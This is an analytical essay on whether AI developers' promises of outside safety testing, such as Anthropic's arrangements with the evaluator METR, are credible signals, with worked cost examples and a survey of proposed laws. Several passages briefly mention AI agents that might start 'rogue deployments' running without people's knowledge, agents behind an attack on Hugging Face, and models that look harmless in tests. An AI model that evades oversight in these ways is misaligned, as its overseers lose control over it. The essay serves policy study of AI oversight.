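OpenAI published a "system card" with GPT-4 in March 2023, setting out the model's risks and the results of safety testing. Researchers who wanted to understand those risks received it well. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner thought it did less to convince people that OpenAI was committed to safety, because the company's other actions overshadowed it. Four months earlier, OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a low-key "research preview". ChatGPT ran on an older model that many customers already used, which is presumably why OpenAI saw no need for such detailed testing. Its success alarmed the large technology companies, and Google set up a "green lane" to get products through its internal reviews faster. OpenAI also faced complaints about copyright, the working conditions of the people who labelled its data, and how easily users could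 get round the models' safeguards.

Anthropic, by contrast, had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released something similarly capable. The three researchers called this an installment cost, since Anthropic was giving up future revenue it could not recover. They found it the more credible signal and believed Anthropic wanted to encourage better industry norms rather than win more market share later.

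The comparison is persuasive about which company gave up more, but lost sales hurt careless companies as well as careful ones. The delay helps outsiders tell them apart only if a careful company gets something from it that a careless one does not. For example, a company that fears a race might value a calmer industry for its own sake. Suppose the delay costs 30 in sales and the calm is worth 15 to the careful company. Its net cost is then 15, less than the 20 it gains from being trusted, while the careless company would pay the full 30.

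Outsiders also had to take Anthropic's word for why it delayed the release, because a company whose product is not ready will release it late too. And Anthropic's restraint did not prevent the rush that followed ChatGPT. CSET's one-page *Summary of Decoding Intentions* cautions that companies may think about the costs of signalling differently from governments, which makes it harder to judge how much Anthropic sacrificed by delaying.

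At least one rival cared about the comparison. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly reprimanded Toner for the paper and told colleagues it was dangerous to OpenAI while US regulators were investigating the company. But he was reacting to a director's criticism, which doesn't show that customers or recruits had noticed Anthropic's delay.

Anthropic later combined the two kinds of signal. According to DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, Anthropic published a 244-page system card in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public because the model was so good at hacking. It gave selected technology companies access so that they could strengthen their defences first. This time outsiders could read the reasons when Anthropic announced the decision, although the company had again chosen what went into the document.

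### How a credible signal gives rivals room to be careful

Amodei says rivals follow because they would otherwise lose recruits or customers. Brundage gives another reason in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, an essay written before the November 2024 US election. He says some rivals would prefer to be careful, but would be at too great a disadvantage unless their competitors were careful too. Credible signals would give them "more breathing room on safety".

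Suppose a test finds a fault in a rival's model. Releasing the model would cost the rival 80 on average in accidents and lawsuits. Waiting to fix it would cost 50 in lost sales if its competitor is also waiting for tests, and 150 if the competitor keeps releasing new models. If the rival is 50% sure its competitor will wait, it expects waiting to cost 100, so it releases the faulty model. If it is 90% sure, it expects waiting to cost 60, so it waits. Waiting becomes the less costly choice above 70%, so a signal can make the rival more careful without removing all its doubts.

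This depends on the rival not gaining too much by releasing its model while the other company waits. If having the market to itself for a while were so valuable that the rival would lose 90 by waiting even when its competitor waits, it would release the model whatever it believed.

Brundage sets a high standard for the signal. Outsiders should be confident that a developer won't cause a catastrophe by accident, help anyone else cause one, or let thieves steal technology that could cause one. They should also be able to trust that the developer's statements about its tests and safeguards are complete and accurate. If the developer started planning to do harm, outsiders should be able to see signs of it early enough to act.

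Brundage takes encouragement from arms control, where rival powers worked out how to inspect each other's nuclear weapons sites, and from chemical factory inspections that protect trade secrets. He also cites Volkswagen, whose cars ran cleaner during emissions tests than on the road. AI developers could cheat similarly by giving auditors a different model from the one they use, and he suggested paying whistleblowers who report it. When he wrote the essay, he thought no testing before release had come close to his standard. Embedded evaluators would be better able to notice a switched model than testers who see only what the company sends them.

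### Whether self-interest discredits the promise

Critics such as Karpf point out that Anthropic had commercial reasons to make its September pledge, including an upcoming share sale and a lead it wants to keep. It also had staff to reassure. According to Nolan, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic the same week as the pledge and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Several Anthropic employees publicly supported him.

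In signalling theory, a sender can act out of self-interest and still send an informative signal. In Spence's model, job applicants get an education because it raises their pay, and employers can still learn from it because education costs more for less productive applicants. Similarly, Anthropic may have made its pledge to please investors and still have told them something true, provided that a careless company in its position would have found the pledge too costly.

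Self-interest matters if the reward for being believed is very large. With four tests, the careless developer in the example expects to lose 32 by promising. If a share sale raised the value of being trusted from 20 to 40, that developer would also have reason to promise, at least some of the time. A critic could accept that Amodei means what he says and still doubt the signal, because a company that didn't mean it might have made the same promise.

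A record of choices that cost the company money would help answer that doubt. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz only partly agrees. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its near-term disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice. Anthropic has also let outsiders publish a conclusion it might not have welcomed. METR wrote in November that the company's models might already have crossed its early warning threshold. But METR also agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, so the finding may have done Anthropic very little harm.

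## The case that these promises are cheap talk

Karpf rejects Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors. He argues that this kind of monitoring doesn't work unless the government requires it and companies risk heavy fines.

He also expects money to undermine the evaluators' independence. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn about as much, he thinks the money will come from people with a large stake in Anthropic. If they earn a fifth of that, he expects them to eventually apply to work there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

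The Enron case supports only part of his argument. US law already required public companies to hire an outside auditor, so Andersen's failure had more to do with who chose and paid the auditor than with a missing legal requirement. On payment, METR is better placed than Andersen was. It has taken no funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones, although it uses a significant amount of free access to their models.

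*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is still too close to the company. METR gets free access that would otherwise cost it millions of dollars. Its recent funding also includes $10 million from a programme at RAND, a research organisation. The programme's money came from a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, though Gyges admits to having no proof that the foundation meant the money to reach METR. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees.

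An evaluator that can only publish its findings has some power, because customers and regulators may react to them. It loses that power if the company can dismiss it before it publishes. Gyges expects METR's staff to know this and to "play nice". Publicly dismissing METR would embarrass Anthropic, so the threat is more serious where a company can end the arrangement without anyone noticing.

Karpf believes Amodei is genuinely concerned, but "not worried enough to delay going public". Delaying the share sale would have been expensive for Anthropic, but probably just as expensive for a careless company, so outsiders might not have learned much from a delay about whether Anthropic is careful. Karpf's remark is more useful as a guess that Anthropic will revise its proposals whenever they get in its way.

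### Who sets the terms

A developer that invites outsiders in can choose what they look at. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company could keep every promise about testing before release while outsiders knew nothing about the models it was running internally. Apollo would gain from this argument because it has been working to become an embedded evaluator, but the attack did involve models that OpenAI was still evaluating.

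Developers can also decide when an outside review is necessary. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the policy promises an independent review of a risk report if the model is "highly capable" (a very high bar) and Anthropic deems the report "significantly redacted". Bringing in a reviewer makes sense when the public can't see the evidence, but Anthropic both makes the redactions and decides whether they are significant. Anthropic has invited reviews that the policy doesn't require, but it could stop without breaking the policy.

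An earlier version of the policy drew similar complaints. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, noted that the chief executive and one other officer made the main decisions about safeguards and release. Under the policy, Anthropic should take account of outside evaluations "when available", but the company did not commit to making any available. That version also doubled the time between full assessments from three months to six. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had pushed its teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality, and Stein-Perlman thought six months was fine for now.

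More generally, he complained that the policy failed the "LeCun test", named after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who is sceptical of catastrophic risks. A policy passes if it would be good enough even at a company whose leaders don't take those risks seriously. A careless developer could adopt a policy that fails this test without changing much, so outsiders learn little when a company adopts one.

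Some proposals for regulation would keep part of this arrangement. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes Gillian Hadfield's idea of "regulatory markets", in which developers would have to pay private regulators that governments license and hold accountable. Supporters expect competition to keep those regulators effective, but regulators might also compete for developers' fees by being lenient.

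### When people mistook a pilot for oversight

METR's early work with AI companies shows how a modest arrangement can reassure people more than it should. METR tried out its methods on leading models in informal pilots, and some people concluded that it officially oversaw all the leading companies and would warn everyone if it saw something really concerning. METR published a post to correct them, explaining that the work "was all under NDA" (a confidentiality agreement) and that it had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

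This misunderstanding could arise even if the companies told the truth. If they said that METR had tested a model, readers would assume that METR was free to report a serious problem. But as with the private tests in the earlier example, a careless company could agree to a confidential pilot about as easily as a careful one, so the pilot gave nobody a good reason to become more confident in either company.

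In October 2024, Stein-Perlman wrote that a more ambitious policy from Anthropic would include strong third-party auditing. An Anthropic employee replied in the comments that no third party he knew of could currently perform such an audit, and cited METR's correction as evidence. He wrote that Anthropic had promised to seek advice from outside experts and to fund new evaluators, but that for now an audit felt like "a fabricated option rather than lack of ambition".

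Another commenter thought he had misread the post. METR had said it was excited to try auditing companies, and it described the obstacles as confidentiality and poor access. Anthropic could remove both by sharing models before release and letting METR publish its findings.

Someone from METR then conceded in a comment that METR lacked the capacity to promise thorough evaluations for every leading company at short notice. But they called companies' willingness to share access and information "a bigger bottleneck", especially for work that took less of METR's time, such as going through a checklist of good practice or placing a METR employee inside a company to observe. They added that it would be "pretty misleading" to conclude that Anthropic would love to try outside oversight but had nobody to do it.

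Anthropic's employee was defending his company's policy and METR stood to gain from better access, so both had a reason to answer as they did. But METR knew its own capacity better than Anthropic did, and it had admitted a weakness that partly supported the employee's case.

### What has changed since 2024

Later events mostly support METR's side of that exchange. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving METR staff the kind of access the 2024 comment had suggested, and within about three weeks METR had published a detailed assessment. Capacity may soon matter more. According to Gyges, METR has told the press it has about 35 employees, and six of them are at Anthropic. If the other four AI developers that signed the White House accord also wanted six each, METR would need 30 people in all, almost its whole staff. Other evaluators could take some of that work, and Anthropic says it is in early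 discussions with several, including Hugging Face.

The terms on which METR works have changed too, but not in a straight line.

| METR's work | What METR could see | Whether a company could stop publication | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pilots, before October 2024 | Too little for a proper evaluation | Yes, the work was confidential | Not applicable |
| Pilot with four companies, February to March 2026 | Their most capable internal models and much private information | No, but a company could withdraw silently | Allowed, and METR did not always mention them |
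| Review of Anthropic's report on misalignment, published 20 October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Yes | Allowed, but Anthropic made none |
| Assessment of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research, published 5 November 2026 | Extensive private data | No | Allowed, and METR could say that Anthropic had made them |

The pilot in early 2026 was a real improvement. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their best internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and had no right to approve the public report. Yet METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* warns that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Until it approved the use of its private information, any of the four could have left for any reason. Readers couldn't have distinguished a company that left after a bad result from one that never took part. Leaving would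 have done the company very little harm, so a careless company could have joined with little risk to itself.

METR also describes how its need for good relationships with the companies affected its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for disputing redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on ability or safety, which a customer or regulator would need to tell a careful developer from a careless one. A reader commented under the report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

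Even so, METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission. The companies might have preferred METR not to publish this finding, but it applied to the group as a whole, which may have made it easier for each company to accept.

The misalignment review came out five days after Anthropic announced METR's new access, but METR had agreed to do the review before the announcement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic didn't, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. That is to Anthropic's credit, but a company that allows one publication can still veto the next.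 The newer terms remove the veto but keep Anthropic's right to redact.

### A promise as a defence against regulation

Karpf suspects that Amodei's proposals would also help the industry write its own rules. He thinks letting AI companies do this is a mistake, even if their leaders mean well. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who has said the agency could already enforce the law against these companies much more aggressively. Gyges goes further and says that offering METR as a serious check looks like an attempt to evade oversight.

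If a promise can prevent regulation, a careless company has more reason to make it than a careful one. In the earlier example, a law that imposed testing and binding delay would cost the careful developer 7 per release and the careless one 32, so a promise that prevented the law would save the careless developer more than four times as much. A regulator who thought a company was promising testing for this reason should become more suspicious of it. One company's promise will rarely decide whether a law passes, but an agreement among most of the leading developers, such as the White House accord, might.

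This motive fits Anthropic less well, because Amodei has asked governments to require outside evaluation. Karpf answers that Anthropic only supports regulation that gives it an advantage, such as rules requiring everyone to do what it already does. He may be right, but a law that costs careful companies 7 and careless ones 32 would also give careful companies an advantage. So support for such a law is at least weak evidence that a company expects to pass the tests.

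Outside testing may also make regulation more likely. A commenter on *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, a post critical of the field, objected that evaluators' work had often been instrumental in getting existing rules passed and taken seriously. To find out whether outside testing does more to advance regulation or delay it, researchers would need to look at what legislators did after companies made their promises, and whether legislators cited those promises as a reason to wait.

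### Three claims that sceptics run together

Sceptics tend to move between saying that a promise costs nothing to make, that nobody can check it, and that the company will drop it when keeping it hurts the company. Any one of these can be true without the others. For example, a promise that METR will test a model by March costs little but is easy to check, while a promise of permanent access could cost a company a lot and still be easy to withdraw.

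Any company risked little by joining the confidential pilots, but it risks more by letting evaluators stay for months and publish without permission, especially if it has something to hide. It would help to know which developers refuse METR's newer terms, and whether any company has lost customers or staff because of an unfavourable report. If developers with poor safety records accept the terms as readily as everyone else, the sceptics are probably right.

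The doubts about METR's independence and small staff are doubts about whether others can check its judgments. METR can reply that its November assessment includes a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The table shows readers what was left out, but it doesn't let them judge that evidence, much of which METR itself thought had several plausible interpretations. A second evaluator with the same access and no ties to METR could test whether METR had interpreted the evidence well. A leak or a lawsuit might eventually show whether METR had missed anything.

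Karpf's point about punishment mainly supports the prediction that companies will drop their promises. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic said openly that it might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that the company has since broken promises people relied on, though it thanks the company for admitting this in advance. The best reply is that sticking to an outdated rule may make nobody safer, and that announcing a change gives others time to respond. The most telling evidence would be a case where an outside evaluator found a serious problem just as a rival was about to launch, and the developer held its model back anyway.

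## The case that only shared or legal rules make the promise count

A developer that holds back a flawed model while a rival launches may lose customers without making the public much safer, because people are still exposed to whatever the rival released. Some people therefore think one company's promise of outside testing matters little until its competitors face the same obligation. Amodei is one of them, although Anthropic made its September pledge alone. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports his November warning that a single company breaking ranks could endanger the public, even if most others operated safely.

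Advocacy groups, which trust the companies less, have reached the same conclusion. On 16 September, four days after Anthropic's pledge, Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the Future of Life Institute and others wrote to Senate leaders. Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), which also signed the letter, published it. The groups called recent voluntary commitments a step forward but complained that they "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked Congress to require independent audits.

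On this view, one company's promise of outside testing is only a first step. The company may mean it, but the promise's value depends on what other companies and lawmakers do next.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A conditional commitment is a promise to do something if others do it too. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks AI companies' safety practices, recommends such commitments for measures that would be good if all the leading developers took them but costly and ineffective if only one did. It says each company should commit to act if it gets assurance that all the others will, and explain how the others could give that assurance.

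Suppose again that a test has found a fault, and that releasing the model anyway would cost the developer 80 in accidents and lawsuits. Waiting to fix it would cost 50 if rivals also wait for their tests and 150 if they don't. A developer may well refuse to promise to wait whatever its rivals do, because it could lose 150 to avoid losing 80. If it promises to wait only when its rivals are under the same rule, it loses 50 if the promise applies and can otherwise release the model and lose 80, as before. If two developers both make this conditional promise, each meets the other's condition, so both wait and each loses 50 instead of 80.

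With these costs, a developer will wait only if it is at least 70% sure that its rivals will too. Suppose it has four rivals, is 90% sure of each, and would lose the full 150 if even one of them went ahead. If the four decide independently, the chance that they all wait is only about 66%, so the developer releases its model. It therefore matters that a company explains what assurance would satisfy it, because a company that says only that it would slow down if others did can always decide that they haven't.

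A conditional offer can also be easy for a careless developer to make. In the earlier example, testing with a binding delay would cost that developer 32 per release, and convincing listeners that it is careful would be worth 20. If the promise takes effect only when every rival has signed, the careless developer can expect to gain from making it if it thinks the chance of them all signing is below about 63%. Listeners should therefore give more credit for a condition that rivals could easily meet than for one they probably never will.

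Anthropic let in embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, but the remaining steps in Amodei's plan require governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together, and the United States to seek coordination with China. Anthropic has taken some smaller steps to slow down by itself. Stanton reports that the company now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on improving future models, and that it has put off training its next model from November to January.

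A law could remove the need for assurance. Suppose it fined developers more than 70 for releasing a model with a fault that testing had found. Releasing the model would then cost the developer more than 150, so it would do better to wait, whatever it expected its rivals to do. The rivals would face the same fine and would also wait. Each would lose 50 by waiting, and none would have to pay the fine.

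### What each proposal would repair

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. The firms fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the new body would vet models before release and could slow the industry if needed. According to ChinaTechNews' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026), the industry would fund the body, technical experts would staff it and the US government would oversee it.

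Each developer largely decides who tests its models, when, and what the testers can see. A single body could set the same terms for every developer and tell each one whether its rivals were complying. A developer that promises outside testing only if its rivals do the same needs that assurance.

The plan's weak point is its funding. Huxiu's *美国拟建新AI监管机构，五大难题待解，对中国有何启示？* (2026) summarises an article in which Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution and two experts from the Council on Foreign Relations criticised the plan. They feared that a body funded by the industry would become the industry's internal certification department. They proposed separating standards writing, building the testing infrastructure and carrying out the tests, and tying companies' funding pledges to access to their models. They also pointed out that AI testing will keep uncovering secrets of interest to intelligence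 agencies, which FINRA never had to handle.

The body Hassabis proposed resembles a trade regulator. A month earlier, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had proposed a system closer to aviation safety regulation. A qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could bring on the other dangers sooner. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft.

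The main problem with a bare promise to delay is that a developer has little reason to keep it once testing has found a fault. A power to block would deal with that problem, but it would also let officials punish a company they disliked. Amodei therefore wanted to limit the power to those four risks and protect companies against political favouritism. In November he extended the proposal to models that a company trains or uses internally. Testing before release would miss those models, as it would have missed the agents behind the Hugging Face attack.

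The power to require tests would achieve little without people to do them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on one blueprint for compulsory testing, argues that such a requirement binds only as far as the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation allows. The blueprint assumes a new industry of private assessors, but the institute suggests that government testers might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five leading developers.

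If private evaluators do the testing, a developer could still choose a lenient one, which would make its promise less informative. A regulator could instead rate evaluators on how often they miss faults that are discovered later, and assign one to each developer.

Pollution audits provide some evidence for this idea. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less.

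Doing the same for AI would be harder. A second inspector can measure a chimney again, but two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is dangerous. There are also few evaluators to assign.

In his November essay, Amodei also proposes a law requiring every leading developer to give embedded evaluators "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices and risk controls. Anthropic can currently end its arrangement with METR if it is willing to accept the embarrassment. Such a law would remove that option and would also require rivals that never wanted evaluators to admit them.

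Access alone might achieve little. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators have too few resources or their findings carry little weight in decisions. It recommends that evaluators test the developer's specific safety claims and report publicly on whether they hold up. A law could guarantee access and perhaps money, but executives could still ignore a report unless someone had the power to act on it.

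### Where the law stands in December 2026

No US federal law requires developers to accept outside testing. The White House accord is voluntary, though the White House has set a 31 December deadline for hiring outside auditors. Three bills in Congress would go further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) found in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ on who would do the testing and what a model would have to pass.

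| Bill | Who would test | What a model would have to pass |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards set by the government, before internal or external use |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

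Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It is still a discussion draft, and it is the only one with sponsors from both parties. Sara Jacobs, one of its Democratic sponsors, said the bill would ensure "Americans' safety never depends on a company's promise" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

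Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take effect 18 months after signing, so even if the president signed it on the first day of the new Congress, they would not apply until July 2028. Until then, outside testing in the United States would depend mainly on voluntary promises and state law.

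California's main law on advanced AI, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework that includes how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require them to hire outside evaluators, but it does require them to follow their own frameworks, so a promise of outside testing can become a legal duty if the company writes it into its framework. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is small next to the $1 billion or more that Anthropic expects to invest in evaluation. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

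In September California passed two laws about AI auditors. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). From that date, only registered auditors may carry out audits needed to comply with state law. The two laws set rules for who can audit, but they don't require leading developers to have their models tested. California lawmakers have since proposed stationing independent safety auditors inside the companies, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026).

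New York's RAISE Act, like SB 53, is a transparency law. Amodei argues in his June essay that it is time to go beyond both.

The European Union comes closest to a general requirement. Its AI Act obliges companies to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models but does not require outside evaluators. Companies that sign the code of practice for such models, published in July 2025, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they look early for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The second exception could become important because so few evaluators are available. Signing is optional, and Meta declined in 2025, although a company that refuses must still show another way that it complies with the Act.

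### What a mandate does to the signal

When the law requires every developer to accept testing, accepting it shows only that a company obeys the law. In the example, the listener's confidence that a developer is careful stays at 50%, as it did when the promise was cheap talk. A voluntary promise with a costly delay is a better way to tell the companies apart.

However, the voluntary promise leaves the careless developer untested. In the separating outcome, the listener knows which company is careless, but that company still releases its models, 60% of which have a problem that testing would have caught. A hospital can then buy from the careful company, but this knowledge does little to protect people whose bank is attacked by the careless company's agents, because they never chose its product. A testing mandate with the power to block releases would keep the faulty models from being released,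 at least when the tests worked.

A mandate can still inform listeners if it requires developers to publish their test results. Developers could then no longer leave people guessing whether they were tested at all. But a law that required testing and kept the findings confidential would remove the signal that developers send by volunteering, without giving the public any information to replace it.

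Companies can still set themselves apart by doing more than the law requires. If the law required only a test before release, a developer could also let evaluators watch training or give up its right to redact their reports. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, with states free to go further, and that complying with it should not protect a company from liability for harm. Both would help preserve companies' reasons to exceed that minimum. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks liability is the hardest part to define, because someone still has to turn a general principle into a standard that courts can apply.

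### Objections to compulsory testing

Evaluators may not yet have tests good enough to write into law. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's auditing laws partly because national and international standards were still developing. Amodei himself says that in 2023 and 2024 he worried that laws would create pointless requirements and miss the real risks, so Anthropic supported only transparency at the time.

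Testing has technical problems. The Carnegie Endowment explained in a 2024 primer that a model that seems harmless in a test may show a dangerous ability when someone prompts it differently or gives it more tools. Evaluators often use tasks easier than the truly dangerous ones to get an early warning, but a law that blocked every model that completed the easier tasks would also block some harmless models. In the earlier example, frequent false alarms made the promise not worth making even for the careful developer. A company can decline such an unreliable test if it is voluntary, but a mandate would force it to accept the delays.

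One reply is that companies should develop the tests voluntarily before governments make them law. The Carnegie primer recommends this for if-then commitments, which require a company to have certain safeguards in place if its model gains a certain dangerous ability. Companies can then find flaws in the rules before regulators enforce them. A single company's promise is therefore useful even if only law will be enough in the end.

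Tabassi and her co-authors argue that because testing is immature, the regulator should be designed carefully but not delayed. They favour continuous supervision over certifying a model once. Requiring access for evaluators also seems safer for now than requiring a particular score, since evaluators can use better tests as they appear without waiting for a new law.

Another objection is that large companies will shape the rules to suit themselves. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) asks who would benefit most from Amodei's proposals. One worry is that costly rules would keep out smaller competitors. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are meant to avoid this by applying their main duties to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, but Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether this spares them. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, also varied its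 requirements by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The opposite worry is that the leading companies will get rules too weak to trouble them. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even create legal obstacles to stopping the release of a dangerous model. Six weeks later, Amodei called in his essay for a power to block models and for states to remain free to pass stronger laws. Anthropic may have changed its mind or responded to the criticism. We can learn more about a company from the text it asks lawmakers to pass than from its general support for regulation.

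Finally, an American law might slow American companies while foreign ones carried on. In the example, a foreign rival that ignores the rules makes waiting more damaging only if it is close enough to take customers or gain a lead. Amodei would try to keep it from getting that close by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, blocking remote access to data centres and protecting American models from theft. These measures might make a delay tolerable, but they would not make the foreign company's models safer.

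The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, recommends that the United States use its talks with China to agree on guidelines for managing rapid advances in AI and to prepare ways of verifying them. It also recommends that national AI institutes work together on verification. In the meantime, a country can require foreign developers to test any model they sell there, as the EU does by applying its AI Act to companies wherever they are based. Such a rule would not cover a model that a foreign developer used only inside its own company, and Apollo Research thinks some of the most severe risks of losing control of AI may arise from that kind of use.

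## Whether outside testing costs a careless developer more

Until shared or legal rules exist, listeners have to judge each company by what it offers voluntarily. An offer of outside testing can show that a company is careful only if the offer would cost a careless company more. Letting evaluators in takes money and staff time, and it can lead to leaked secrets, a late release, an embarrassing report or new attention from regulators. Some of these costs are about the same for careful and careless developers.

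### Fees, staff time and leaks

METR's assessment of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 went deeper than most outside testing, but it took little labour. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, or roughly half a year's work for one person, and METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees.

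METR's donors pay for its staff, and in August METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. So the main expense for a developer that works with METR is its own employees' time. A careless developer might take longer to find poorly kept records, while a careful one might have more records to explain. Either way, the expense would be small for a leading AI company.

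Anthropic's far larger spending on its work with Accenture doesn't set it apart either, since a careless company with enough money could match it.

Leaks could be much more damaging. An embedded evaluator learns how a company trains its models, which is information its rivals would want. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information either time.

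Most of the damage from a leak would be the same for both types of developer. Suppose the chance of a leak is 2%, and stolen training secrets would cost either developer 200. Evidence of sloppy safety work might cost the careless one another 50. The expected cost is then 4 for the careful developer and 5 for the careless one, so the risk of leaks works much like a similar fee for both. If the careful developer has more valuable secrets, the risk could even deter it more than the careless one.

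### The February risk report

An unfavourable finding is more promising as a signal, because evaluators are more likely to find something bad at a careless company. How well it works depends on how much the finding harms the company. METR has twice published serious criticism of what Anthropic told the public about automated research, and these cases give some idea of the harm.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The worry is that AI that can do research alone could produce dangerous technology, including more powerful AI, faster than people can make it safe. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that those tests could no longer rule this out. The company instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

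METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults in that survey. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months and with modest improvements to the software around it. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 40% would have chosen that answer, although 40% is far too high to support a claim of very low risk.

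Five of the 16 employees at first gave less reassuring answers. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of them had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also thought that when a company follows up only with people who gave less reassuring answers, they might feel pushed to give more reassuring ones.

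METR also objected, more broadly, that AI could speed up research enormously without fully automating it. If AI did all the engineering and ran and analysed all the experiments, while people chose only the overall direction, progress could still become dangerously fast.

METR reached these conclusions using an internal review of the report, some of Anthropic's monitoring results, the survey questions and details of the follow-up. It judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low, and METR would probably have disagreed with that conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any credible report, after months of use, of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field.

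Anthropic saw a list of METR's disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. It could have vetoed the review but let METR publish it on 8 May without redactions. METR expected Anthropic to correct its description of the survey and wrote a second version that took that correction into account. METR recommends the original version, which covers the report as Anthropic first wrote it (METR, 2026).

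The review seems to have done Anthropic no harm beyond the expected correction. It did not delay the model's release, because the model was already on sale. A careless developer could have put up with the same criticism.

### The November assessment

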